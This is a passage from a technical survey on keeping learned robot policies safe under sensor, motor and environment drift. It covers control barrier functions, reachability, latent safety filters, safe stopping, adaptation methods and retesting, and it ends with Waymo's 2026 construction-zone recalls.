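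For more complicated machines, engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to return the machine to a stable state. Nesti and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum. For a small rover, whose hazards are hard to express in equations, they used simple limits on speed and distance.

A larger certified region gives the policy more freedom. If engineers can certify only part of the true region, the monitor takes over in states where the policy could safely have continued. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues address this by giving the monitor several safe controllers and recalculating the region for the current context (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

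A monitor can also switch controllers when a failure predictor outputs a high risk score, but it then won't respond to failures the predictor fails to detect. The monitor needs a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the threshold.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the policy's whole action. A control barrier function (CBF) lets a filter change the action only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it is unsafe. If the wheeled robot must stay at least d_min from an obstacle at distance d, a natural choice is

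h = d − d_min.

The safe set is every state with h ≥ 0. To keep the robot inside it, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that engineers choose. More general versions replace γh with another increasing function of h. The robot may use up its remaining distance, but it has to do so more slowly as h approaches zero. If h falls as fast as the rule allows, it follows h(0) · e^(−γt). With γ = 2 per second and 1 metre to spare, 14 centimetres remain after one second and 2 centimetres after two, and h never reaches zero.

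Driving towards the obstacle at speed v reduces d at the rate v, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ γ(d − d_min).

At each step, the filter finds the permitted action u closest to the policy's proposal u_policy:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0.

For many robots, dh/dt is a linear function of the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can often solve in under a millisecond. If the robot has 0.1 metres to spare and γ is 2, it may approach the obstacle at no more than 0.2 metres a second. If the policy proposes moving at 0.4 metres a second towards the obstacle and 0.3 sideways, the filter lowers the approach speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

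A robot that starts in the safe set provably stays there if the filter has the robot's true state and an accurate model of how it moves, acts continuously, and always has a permitted action available. Drift can make any of these conditions false.

### The speed limit under drift

Suppose d_min is 0.4 metres and the distance sensor starts to read 0.1 metres too long. The filter then allows a speed of γ(d + 0.1 − d_min), which reaches zero only when the true distance is 0.3 metres. The robot can come 0.1 metres too close while the measured distance stays at or above d_min.

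A motor that runs faster than commanded is less of a problem in this simple model. If the robot moves at g times the commanded speed, h follows h(0) · e^(−gγt). With g = 1.5, h falls faster than intended but never reaches zero, because the filter lowers the commanded speed as the measured distance shrinks.

Real filters work in steps, however, and the robot holds each command for a time Δ. After one step,

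h_new = (1 − gγΔ) · h_old.

If gγΔ is greater than 1, h becomes negative. With γ = 2 and Δ = 0.4 seconds, an accurate motor gives gγΔ = 0.8, and the robot stops short of the limit. With g = 1.5, the product is 1.2. If the robot then has 0.5 metres to spare, the filter allows 1 metre a second, but the motor delivers 1.5, so the robot travels 0.6 metres in the step and ends up 0.1 metres too close.

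A filter that checks the robot only once per half-second action chunk has γΔ = 1, so a motor that runs even slightly fast would carry the robot past the limit. If the filter runs every 10 milliseconds, gγΔ is only 0.03 even with the fast motor.

A margin m can restore safety:

v ≤ γ(d − d_min − m).

A margin of 0.1 metres covers the sensor error. If the robot's top commanded speed is 1 metre a second, the fast motor can make it overshoot by at most another 0.1 metres, so a total margin of 0.2 metres covers both faults.

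This margin restricts the robot even when nothing has drifted. With an accurate sensor and motor, it now stops 0.6 metres from an obstacle instead of 0.4. If it has to come within 0.5 metres of the arm's base to deliver a box, it can no longer make the delivery. It also slows down earlier, because its speed limit at 0.7 metres from the obstacle is now 0.2 metres a second instead of 0.6. To prevent only the overshoot, engineers could lower γ from 2 to 1.67, which makes the final approach take 20% longer, or run the filter more often, which only requires more computing time.

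Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) address the time-step problem for a wide class of machines in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*. They show that safety is not guaranteed if a robot meets the continuous rule only when it takes measurements, and they derive corrections that guarantee it. The corrections keep the robot out of a strip along the edge of the safe set, and longer time steps require a wider strip.

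A margin for sensor error works only if the maximum error is known. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proved safety under imperfect measurements and tested their filter on a Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera. But if the wheeled robot's sensor bracket slips further and the reading becomes 0.3 metres too long, a 0.2-metre margin leaves the robot 0.1 metres too close, even with an accurate motor.

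Sensor error is harder to handle when the robot has to steer around something. If a pole may be slightly to the left or right, no single turn is safe in both cases. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) says that filters become too cautious when they require one action to be safe for every possible position, while filters that use the estimated position and add a margin tend to allow collisions as the error grows.

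Their compromise assumes the worst case for the part of the rule that does not depend on the action, and uses the estimated position to decide which way to steer. They also trained a small network to replace the worst-case calculation with a less cautious margin. Using this network, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot crossed an obstacle field despite errors in its estimated position that caused collisions with a standard CBF filter. The network's margin has no formal guarantee, and someone still has to supply a bound on the estimation error as an input.

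### Checking that the robot can still stop

The speed limit v ≤ γ(d − d_min) assumes that the robot can slow down as quickly as the rule requires. A robot driving exactly at the limit must brake at γv, which is 2 metres per second squared at 1 metre per second. If worn brakes can provide only half that deceleration, the robot cannot follow the rule, so it can be in a state with h > 0 and already be certain to break its limit.

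Reachability analysis calculates which states a machine can still get to, and from which it can still avoid an accident. One version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives each state a value V, the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, no action can save it. For the wheeled robot while it is moving, ignoring reaction time,

V = d − d_min − v²/2b.

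When the robot is 0.8 metres from an obstacle and moving at 1 metre a second, V is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 metres with good brakes and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 metres with worn ones. A filter that still uses the old value of b accepts a state from which the robot can't stop in time. Calculating V exactly is also impractical for complex robots, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

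Predictive filters simulate a short stretch of the future at each step instead of calculating V for every state in advance. They allow the policy's action only if the robot could safely continue afterwards, for example by stopping. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stopping plan that passed. These filters can account for disturbances up to a stated size, but the survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed bounds.

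### Filters learned from images

For some hazards, nobody can write down a formula for h. For example, a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but spilling is hard to express in joint angles and distances. A latent safety filter learns the limit from images. It uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts how z will change after an action. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from z. The system then trains inside the world model to learn an approximate safety value V(z) and a fallback policy that steers away from failure.

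Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, tested this on the bag of sweets, with 60 trials per method. Without a filter, the arm lifted the bag safely in 38% of trials and spilled sweets in the rest. A filter that switched to the fallback policy prevented every spill, but success stayed at 38% because the arm often stalled. The team then trained V(z) to change more smoothly and to evaluate the task policy's actions more accurately. The filter could then choose a permitted action close to the policy's own, which raised success to 80%, again with no spills.

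A latent filter can respond only to information in z, the compressed representation that the world model's encoder produces from images. If the encoder maps a full bag and an empty bag to the same z, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines how conservative a filter must be because of this missing information.

The filter's world model can also become outdated along with the policy. Both reflect the earlier conditions they were trained under, so a camera that slips can cause errors in both at once. The risk is greater if the policy and the filter share a model, because one prediction error can then make a bad action appear both useful and safe.

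Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what happens when the world model is wrong in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model for a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three existing latent filters let the car hit an obstacle, although two of them included checks for model error. One check looked for disagreement among several prediction networks, but they all made similar wrong predictions. The other compared the safety value with its training target, but both came from the same outdated model.

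Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted z with the z calculated from the next image. It uses adaptive conformal inference to size a region around its next prediction based on recent errors, and scores the action by the lowest safety value in that region. In the slippery area the errors grew, the region expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested it on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using recorded movements that had succeeded or failed. When images arrived about two-thirds of a second late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier filter. The extra calculation raised the time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still short enough for the robot to take 15 steps a second.

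In a simulated task with delayed images and altered time steps, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest safety failures, but its caution often stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, though it left more tasks unfinished than it did without the delays and altered time steps.

Comparing predictions with observations can't reveal every error. Suppose the wheeled robot's distance sensor always reads 0.1 metres too long. At a true distance of 1 metre, it reads 1.1. After the robot moves forward 0.1 metres, the model predicts a reading of 1.0 and the sensor reads 1.0, although the true distance is 0.9. The prediction error is zero, but the robot is closer than the filter calculates. A second sensor of a different kind could expose the bias. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives a related reason to use different algorithms or sensors: copies of a learned component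 can fail together.

### When the filter causes the shift

A safety filter can push a policy into unfamiliar states. If the demonstrations show the arm moving straight to a basket and the filter forces it around an obstacle, the arm approaches the basket from a position that never appeared in training. The policy's next action may be poor even though the filter has prevented a collision.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) measured this effect with a real arm and two VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in its direct path. The filter located the obstacle with a colour and depth camera, enclosed it and the gripper in ellipsoids, and used a CBF to keep the ellipsoids apart. Each policy was trained on 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set, the arm always took the direct path. One of the other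 two sets replaced 150 of these demonstrations with varied paths through free space, and the other replaced 150 with detours around obstacles. The table shows the success rates over 20 attempts each.

| | π₀.₅, sponge | π₀.₅, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary demonstrations | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter, ordinary demonstrations | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
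| Filter, varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, detours around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the robot collided in every attempt, including the successful ones in the first row. With the filter, it never collided in these tests, but π₀.₅ rarely finished its task unless it had been trained on more varied movements. Unfamiliar states don't fully explain the drop from the first row to the second, because the task is also harder when the robot must go around the obstacle. The improvement in the lower rows is better evidence of their effect, since the filter, the obstacles and the number of demonstrations stayed the same.

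Policies trained on varied demonstrations still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for π₀.₅ in the sponge task, the policy trained on varied paths collided in 20% of attempts when the obstacles were familiar and 50% when they were altered. The policy trained on detours collided more often, in 35% and 65% of attempts.

Another remedy is to slow the robot without changing its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) calls this path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS. PACS turns each action chunk into a smooth path and calculates the space the robot and any nearby person could occupy over the next moments. The robot continues only if it could still brake along the same path before a collision. In tasks that require contact, such as feeding someone, it has to slow down enough for any impact to be harmless. The policy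 receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still look normal when the robot slows or stops.

When a real robot arm sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table, PACS succeeded in 80% of attempts and a CBF filter in 43%. The policy alone finished the task 77% of the time but broke the safety rule in every attempt. In three simulated tasks with a moving object, PACS averaged a 69% success rate and the CBF filter 4%. With its safety stops turned off, PACS averaged 70%, so braking barely reduced its success rate.

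Braking works well if a person reaches across the table and then moves away. But if someone leaves a crate in the arm's path, a robot that can only brake will wait indefinitely. To complete the task, the robot needs a policy that can continue after a detour.

### Training with the filter switched on

A policy can also learn to work with its filter if the filter is active during training. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trains a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot this way to walk to a goal between obstacles. For each command, the filter checks the current distance to the obstacles and simulates a backup manoeuvre in which the robot comes to rest. It compares the robot's position at 20 future moments with obstacle points from 120 laser directions, which gives 2,400 conditions. A smooth approximation of the minimum combines these and the other limits into one number, so the filter can calculate the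 nearest permitted command with a formula instead of a search. This takes 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 30.5 for solving the full problem.

Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five simulated maps with round obstacles and tested it on three new ones. The low-shift map had more obstacles, still arranged in rows. The medium-shift map had narrower passages, and the high-shift map had new obstacle shapes and sizes and even narrower passages. The table gives success rates over 500 episodes per map.

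| | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that checks only the current state | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| Backup check, solved by numerical optimisation | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

Both methods with a backup check did much better than the filter that checks only the current state. SAFTER scored higher than the numerical version on one map and lower on the other two, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking that the robot can still stop.

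Success also depended on how training accounted for the filter. SAFTER's policy learns from how the filter changes each proposed command. When Cinun and Hu trained it as if any change in the proposed command changed the executed command by the same amount, success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. On the training maps, SAFTER's policy reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes with the filter off and 99.7% with it on.

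On a real Go2, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3% of 30 trials on one layout and 76.7% of 30 on another. The best alternative tested on each layout succeeded in 63.3% and 16.7%, respectively. In simulation, SAFTER generally took longer to reach the goal than the filters without a backup check. All these tests changed only the arrangement of fixed obstacles on flat ground, which is environment drift, so they give little evidence about how SAFTER handles worn legs or a biased laser.

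Cinun and Hu prove that their rule keeps the robot safe, yet 38.6% of episodes on the high-shift map ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The proof covers a simplified robot that moves in a plane and whose filter acts continuously, whereas the simulated robot walks on four legs, can fall over, and receives a new command only ten times a second. The proof also covers the backup manoeuvre only at the sampled moments.

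### Formal guarantees and measured results

The table lists what each formal result covers and one kind of drift that would break its assumptions.

| Method | Formal guarantee | Main assumptions | Drift that breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The safe controller can recover from any state in its certified region | Correct model of the machine, timely switch | Brakes wear |
| Standard CBF | The robot stays in the safe set | True state known, correct model, continuous action, a permitted action exists | Distance sensor becomes biased |
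| CBF with a margin for sensor error | The same, despite sensor error | Error within a known bound, plus the other CBF assumptions | Bracket slips beyond the bound |
| PACS | No collision while the robot moves, or only harmless contact | Limits on people's movement, sensor error and delay, and the arm's deviation from its path | Joints develop play |
| SAFTER | The simplified robot stays safe and can reach a safe stop | Correct planar model, continuous action, backup path checked at sampled moments | Legs respond more slowly |
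| Cao and Bansal's filter | A limit on how often prediction errors exceed the assumed region | New runs resemble the calibration runs | A new fault changes the errors |

Cao and Bansal's guarantee for their filter covers prediction errors, not collisions, and they state that the method does not formally guarantee safety. Nakamura and colleagues likewise report only how safe their system was in tests. They had no spills in 60 trials, but at 95% confidence the true spill rate could still be up to about 5%, and this bound applies only to the conditions they tested.

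Many systems combine a formal rule with a component that engineers have only tested. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the CBF gives a mathematical reason why two ellipsoids should not touch, but an image detector and a depth camera determine whether the obstacle's ellipsoid encloses the real obstacle. There were no collisions in the 240 filtered attempts with familiar obstacles. However, the experiments changed the obstacles and not the camera, so they don't show whether the filter would still work if the camera were knocked out of place.

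## Stopping, repairing and adapting after drift is found

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot must first reach a state where it can wait safely. Engineers in automated driving call this the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. A trip may have to end because of a breakdown, a failure of the driving system or a departure from the operational design domain (ODD).

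The right way to stop depends on the machine and the fault. According to Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might steer to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might halt at once.

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually freeze, unless it is holding something hot or fragile, but a walking robot can't because it could fall. If a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor and its joints lock when it is leaning 2° past its balance point, it topples roughly like a rigid pole and reaches a 30° lean after about one second. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing while it lowers itself or finds support, which takes working motors and some battery charge. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that a robot accept a task only if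 it has enough power both to finish and to recover safely.

A car that stops in its lane stays upright, but it may block traffic or be hit from behind. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that a stopping place can become unsafe as traffic changes. A human operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in a dangerous place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Reporting rules can omit unsafe stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of proposals for UN rules on automated driving, includes a comment from SAE International that the draft did not require a report when a car stopped in an unsafe place.

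### The time budget

The whole response has to fit into the time before harm occurs:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until harm.

Suppose the warehouse arm is carrying a box at 0.5 metres a second when a cart pushes the shelf towards it, leaving a gap of 0.35 metres. The arm has 0.7 seconds to stop before the box hits the shelf. If the monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the change, the software 0.1 seconds to choose a response and the arm 0.3 seconds to stop, the total is 0.9 seconds, which is too long. At half the speed, the arm has 1.4 seconds and stops in time. Slowing down at the first sign of trouble can therefore make a later stop possible, and it reduces output less than stopping at every doubtful reading.

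Slow drift leaves much more time to respond. If the camera bracket slips by a tenth of a degree a day, an alarm set at 0.3° goes off two days before the slip reaches the 0.5° limit, so a technician can tighten the bracket after the shift.

### Handing over to a person

People are too slow to prevent many collisions and falls. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and act, a wheeled robot that keeps driving at 1 metre a second covers 10 metres. The robot should therefore reach its minimal risk condition by itself, for instance by switching to a backup controller, and then ask for help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns people the decisions that can wait, such as how to recover and whether the robot may resume. It recommends measuring how long they take under a realistic workload, and telling them the robot's state, the hazard, the available actions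 and the time left. The system should also record whether the operator or the robot is in control, because otherwise each may wait for the other to act.

Drift can also overload the operators. Suppose one person looks after 20 arms, and each arm sends one help request an hour that takes two minutes to handle. That is 40 minutes of work an hour. If a change in the lighting doubles the requests, the work rises to 80 minutes an hour and the queue keeps growing.

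Before the robot resumes, a person or an automated system has to check what has physically happened. *Physical AI* gives the example of a laboratory robot that dispenses a liquid but loses the message confirming it. If the robot repeats the command after a restart, it doubles the dose. The monograph also recommends correcting the cause of a failure before trying again, for example by realigning a jammed part or letting a hot motor cool.

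Recovery is especially valuable in long tasks. If a step succeeds with probability p, the system detects a failure with probability d, and one recovery attempt then works with probability r, the step eventually succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) · d · r.

If each step of a 50-step task succeeds 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. If the robot also detects 90% of failed steps and recovers from 80% of those it detects, each step succeeds 99.44% of the time and the whole task about 76%. Drift can make this estimate too optimistic, because a camera that has turned out of position may cause the same error in every step and every recovery attempt.

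### Finding the cause in the log

Several kinds of drift can make the arm miss a box, so a log that contains only "missed" is of little use for choosing a repair. *Physical AI* recommends recording the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software versions, any human intervention and the verified outcome. For the warehouse arm, these records could separate the likely causes as follows:

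| Cause | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| Weak motor | Measured movement falls short of the command, mostly at high temperatures |
| Turned camera | A fixed marker has moved in the image, while commands and joint readings agree |
| Biased encoder | Joint readings match the command, but the camera shows the gripper in the wrong place and the marker in the right one |
| Worn pads | The gripper closes in the right place with its usual force, and the box slips |
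| New packaging | The marker and movements are normal, and failures cluster on one product |
| New software | Failures begin with the update, while arms on the old version are unaffected |

These patterns are only clues, since two faults may coincide. The records also need accurate timestamps. If the gripper moves at 0.5 metres a second and its camera and encoder clocks differ by 20 milliseconds, its logged position will be a centimetre from its position in the image, which looks like a calibration error. Grover and colleagues list clock synchronisation among the things that degrade over long deployments, so the clocks need checking too.

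### Repair, adaptation or retraining

Once the cause is known, the operator can choose a remedy. A loose camera or worn pads need repair or recalibration, while a lasting change that the sensors measure correctly, such as a switch to glossy packaging, may justify retraining. Adapting during operation suits a temporary change, such as a motor that warms up every afternoon, or a fault that the robot must work around until a technician arrives.

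*Physical AI* warns against retraining a policy to make up for wear, which can cause trouble later. Suppose a motor delivers only 70% of each commanded movement. Engineers retrain the policy, which learns to command 71 millimetres when the gripper should move 50. The success rate recovers, so nobody inspects the motor, and it continues to wear. When it fails and a technician replaces it, the new motor moves the gripper the full 71 millimetres, an overshoot of 21 that exceeds the 15-millimetre margin. If ten arms share the policy, the other nine start to overshoot as soon as they receive the update.

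The same objection applies to adaptation if it hides the fault. An adaptive system should therefore report how much it is correcting. If the correction grows from 5% to 30% over a month, the motor needs attention even if the arm hasn't dropped a box.

### Correcting commands for a weakened motor

Sagar and Senanayake, whose tests of overheated motors appeared earlier, also developed a correction called Telemetry-Aware Action Rectification, or TeAR. It is a small network between the policy and the motor controller. It reads the proposed action, the robot's state and each joint's temperature, current and voltage, then calculates

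corrected command = gain × proposed command + shift.

Commands run from −1 to 1. The gain can range from 0.25 to 1.75, and the shift from −0.3 to 0.3. When all the readings are normal, the gain is 1 and the shift is 0, so the policy's command passes through unchanged.

Sagar and Senanayake trained TeAR on demonstrated actions paired with made-up motor readings. For each pair, they calculated the stronger command that would produce the original movement. If a motor has 80% of its capacity left, a command of 0.4 becomes 0.5. This correction is limited by the robot's maximum command of 1. At 60% capacity, a command of 0.9 would have to become 1.5, so the robot sends 1 and the arm moves as it would for a command of 0.6 at full capacity.

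In simulation, TeAR raised average success for all 18 combinations of policy and task, by 4 to 45 percentage points. Each was tested under seven mixtures of heat, current limits and low voltage. The largest gain was for GR00T N1.5 lifting a block. With moderate levels of all three problems, its success rose from 16% to 92%. But TeAR sometimes lowered success. Under low voltage alone, a small imitation policy lifted the block in 40% of attempts with TeAR and 45% without it.

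In those tests, the simulated motors followed the same assumed curves used to generate TeAR's training targets. When the team changed the curves, TeAR raised average success on four combinations from 25.6% to 31.8%, though the 95% interval for the gain just includes zero. Dividing each command by the capacity that the old curves predicted gave 30.6%, so most of the benefit in this harder test may come from reading the motors' condition rather than from the learned network.

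The team then tested TeAR on a real low-cost arm, with 20 attempts per condition. With a hot shoulder joint, success rose from 75% to 85%, and with a hot shoulder and wrist it rose from 70% to 85%. These gains are two and three extra successes, so they could be due to chance. The real test covered only heat, so the evidence for current and voltage comes entirely from simulation. TeAR also can't correct for a turned camera or a loose joint if the motor readings stay normal. A stronger command may heat a hot motor further, which is a reason to let the motor cool instead of continuing to correct for the heat.

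### Learning from the sensors that still work

A biased joint encoder gives the policy wrong readings even though the robot's motors work normally. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a group of small networks, each of which receives a different random subset of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that never used it are unaffected.

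Each network proposes an action μ and a variance σ², which is large when it is unsure. The system combines the proposals one at a time. If the combined proposal so far is m with variance v, the next network changes it to

m + k(μ − m), where k = v / (v + σ²).

Suppose one network outputs a target joint angle of 10° with a variance of 1, and a second, which relies on the faulty encoder, outputs 30° with a variance of 9. Then k is 0.1 and the combined action is 12°, compared with 20° for a plain average. After every step, the system also trains each network slightly towards the combined action, with more weight on those with higher variance, so no person has to supply the correct action.

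The method depends on networks giving a high variance when their proposed actions are unreliable. If the second network had proposed 30° with a variance of only 0.1, the combined action would have been about 28°, and training would have pulled the sound network towards the wrong answer.

Lemmel and colleagues ran all their tests on simulated walkers. In the first, they shifted one leg-angle reading of a four-legged robot, which could then no longer walk. Groups whose networks each saw about 50% or 70% of the readings regained close to their original performance over 100 episodes of learning. A group whose networks saw every reading did not recover, and no group recovered with learning switched off. When a different leg-angle reading dropped to zero, the group recovered only partly. In a third test, noise in two readings grew steadily, and a two-legged runner travelled further before collapsing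 when learning was switched on.

The simulator could restart the four-legged robot after each episode, but a real robot might damage itself long before it had relearned to walk. For a robot in service, the method would be more useful against a small bias that still lets the robot move. Lemmel and colleagues have not yet tested the method with several simultaneous sensor faults or on a physical robot.

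### Planning a way back to the task

A third approach intervenes only when the policy gets stuck. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on a policy's past successes and failures to estimate whether it is still making progress on its task. When progress stops, a planner takes the policy's next action chunk and generates many variations of it. A world model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner picks the one after which the policy seems most likely to succeed. The robot executes a few of these actions, then the policy takes over again. A planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds, compared with 180 for the policy itself.

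They tested this on a real arm that had to open a lunchbox with a cloth lid within 30 seconds, without spilling the contents. All 105 demonstrations had started from the same arm position. With starting positions changed by up to 9°, the policy succeeded in 40% of 120 attempts alone and 60% of 50 attempts with the planner, a gain of 20 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 36). The team ran the attempts without the planner first and used them to train the planner, so any change in the room or the arm between the two sets could also have affected the result.

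The planner intervened in 34 of the 50 attempts, and 20 of those still failed. All 16 attempts without an intervention succeeded. The monitor therefore detected every failure, but the planner often did not find a correction that worked.

In simulation, the team ran π₀.₅ on LIBERO-Goal with changed starting positions and object locations. Adding the planner raised success from 72.6% to 81.5% over 3,000 pairs of attempts. It rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and spoiled 102 that would have succeeded, or about 45% of the failures and 5% of the successes. At those rates, a policy that failed in only 5% of attempts would do worse with the planner, gaining about 22 successes and losing about 44 in 1,000 attempts. But the rates vary by task. On a task where π₀.₅ already succeeded 98% of the time, the planner intervened in 5 of 300 attempts and spoiled none.

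The three methods deal with different problems, and the tests on real robots cover only a small part of them:

| Method | Changes tested in simulation | Changes tested on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| TeAR | Motor heat, current limits, low voltage | Motor heat |
| Self-repairing ensembles | Shifted, missing or noisy sensor readings | None |
| Back on Track | Starting position, object locations | Starting position |

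The lunchbox result is the best-supported real-robot gain, but the change was present before each episode began. The result doesn't show that the planner would help with a slipped camera, which could also cause errors in the planner's monitor and world model.

### New drift from the remedy

Adaptation changes the policy or its commands but leaves the tests, monitors and filters around it unchanged. This is a software form of model drift that the operator introduces deliberately.

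In Crosby and colleagues' simulations, a planner raised π₀.₅'s success at opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside from 57.0% to 67.0%. Fine-tuning the policy on its own successful attempts alone raised success to 75.3%, but adding the old planner to the fine-tuned policy lowered it to 66.0%. The monitor still flagged about 88% of failures, so the team attributes the drop to the world model, which predicts this task poorly. On another drawer task, the same combination raised success from 81.0% to 95.3%, so the effect of an update has to be measured task by task.

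Even a correction that doesn't change the policy's weights can interfere with a safety filter. Suppose a filter caps the warehouse arm's speed at 0.5 metres a second and approves a command of 0.4. If a faulty temperature sensor then causes the correction to multiply the command by 1.75, the healthy motor moves the arm at 0.7. The filter therefore has to check the corrected command. But if the motor is in fact weak and a command of 0.7 would move the arm at only 0.4, the filter will reduce the command unnecessarily unless it also uses the measured speed.

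After its first update, a policy that learns at every step is no longer the version that was tested. A monitor that also learns after deployment may follow some of the change, but it needs outcomes to learn from. It is safer to stop the learning, save the adapted policy as a new version and test it before relying on it.

### Testing again after a change

*Physical AI* recommends new physical trials that cover the conditions that caused the failure, tasks that the old policy did well, and ordinary variation in daily work. For a policy retrained on glossy boxes, that means testing it on glossy boxes, the old brown ones, and both in the usual range of light and positions. Engineers should keep these trials separate from the episodes they used to develop the update. Replaying old recordings is not enough, because the new policy would have moved differently and so received different images.

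Small tests can miss serious faults. If the new policy succeeds in all 20 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent trials without a failure. At ten seconds a box, the warehouse arm could finish those in under an hour, but a robot that does one long task a day would need most of a year.

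The monograph suggests installing the update on a few robots first, while others keep the old version for comparison. The trials should include warm motors and repeated cycles, and engineers should report results separately for each hardware version. For example, if success rises from 95% to 98% on 90 arms with new grippers but falls from 95% to 80% on 10 arms with old grippers, the average rises to 96.2% even though the arms with old grippers fail four times as often as before.

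If robot arms drop more objects after an update, engineers should halt the rollout, safely stop the affected arms and restore the last tested combination of policy, controller settings and firmware. Each arm then needs a calibration check and a set of test picks before it returns to work, because restoring the earlier version would not fix a mechanical fault such as a loose bracket.

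## Robotaxis outside their intended conditions, 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi company has to keep thousands of cars within their operating bounds at once. Because the cars run much the same software, a scene that one car misinterprets may well cause the same error in others, but one update or change to a shared map can also correct the whole fleet. Several times in 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, restricted where its cars could drive. Its recall reports to the US government describe what went wrong and what the company changed.

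### How California approves an operating domain

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a manufacturer applying for a deployment permit must state its cars' operational design domain (ODD). The DMV issues the permit if the application is complete and it judges that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs new approval before extending the area where the cars operate.

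Under rules that the DMV approved in April 2026, manufacturers of ordinary cars must first complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Each 50,000-mile phase could easily miss a rare error. A car that wrongly enters a closed lane once in a million miles, on average, has a 95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without doing so.

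A company that wants to charge fares also needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission. The commission reviews the company's passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders get help, and leaves driving safety to the DMV. When Waymo first applied to charge for driverless rides, in 2022, its ODD covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in 2024, San José in March 2025 and further areas in November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The commission approved passenger service for that last expansion in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV.

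The permitted area can also shrink while cars are on the road. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones, declared by local emergency officials, that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. If a company's cars break this rule, its permit may be restricted or suspended.

### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

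US manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo described its first construction-zone problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

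On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and finished the update by June 29.

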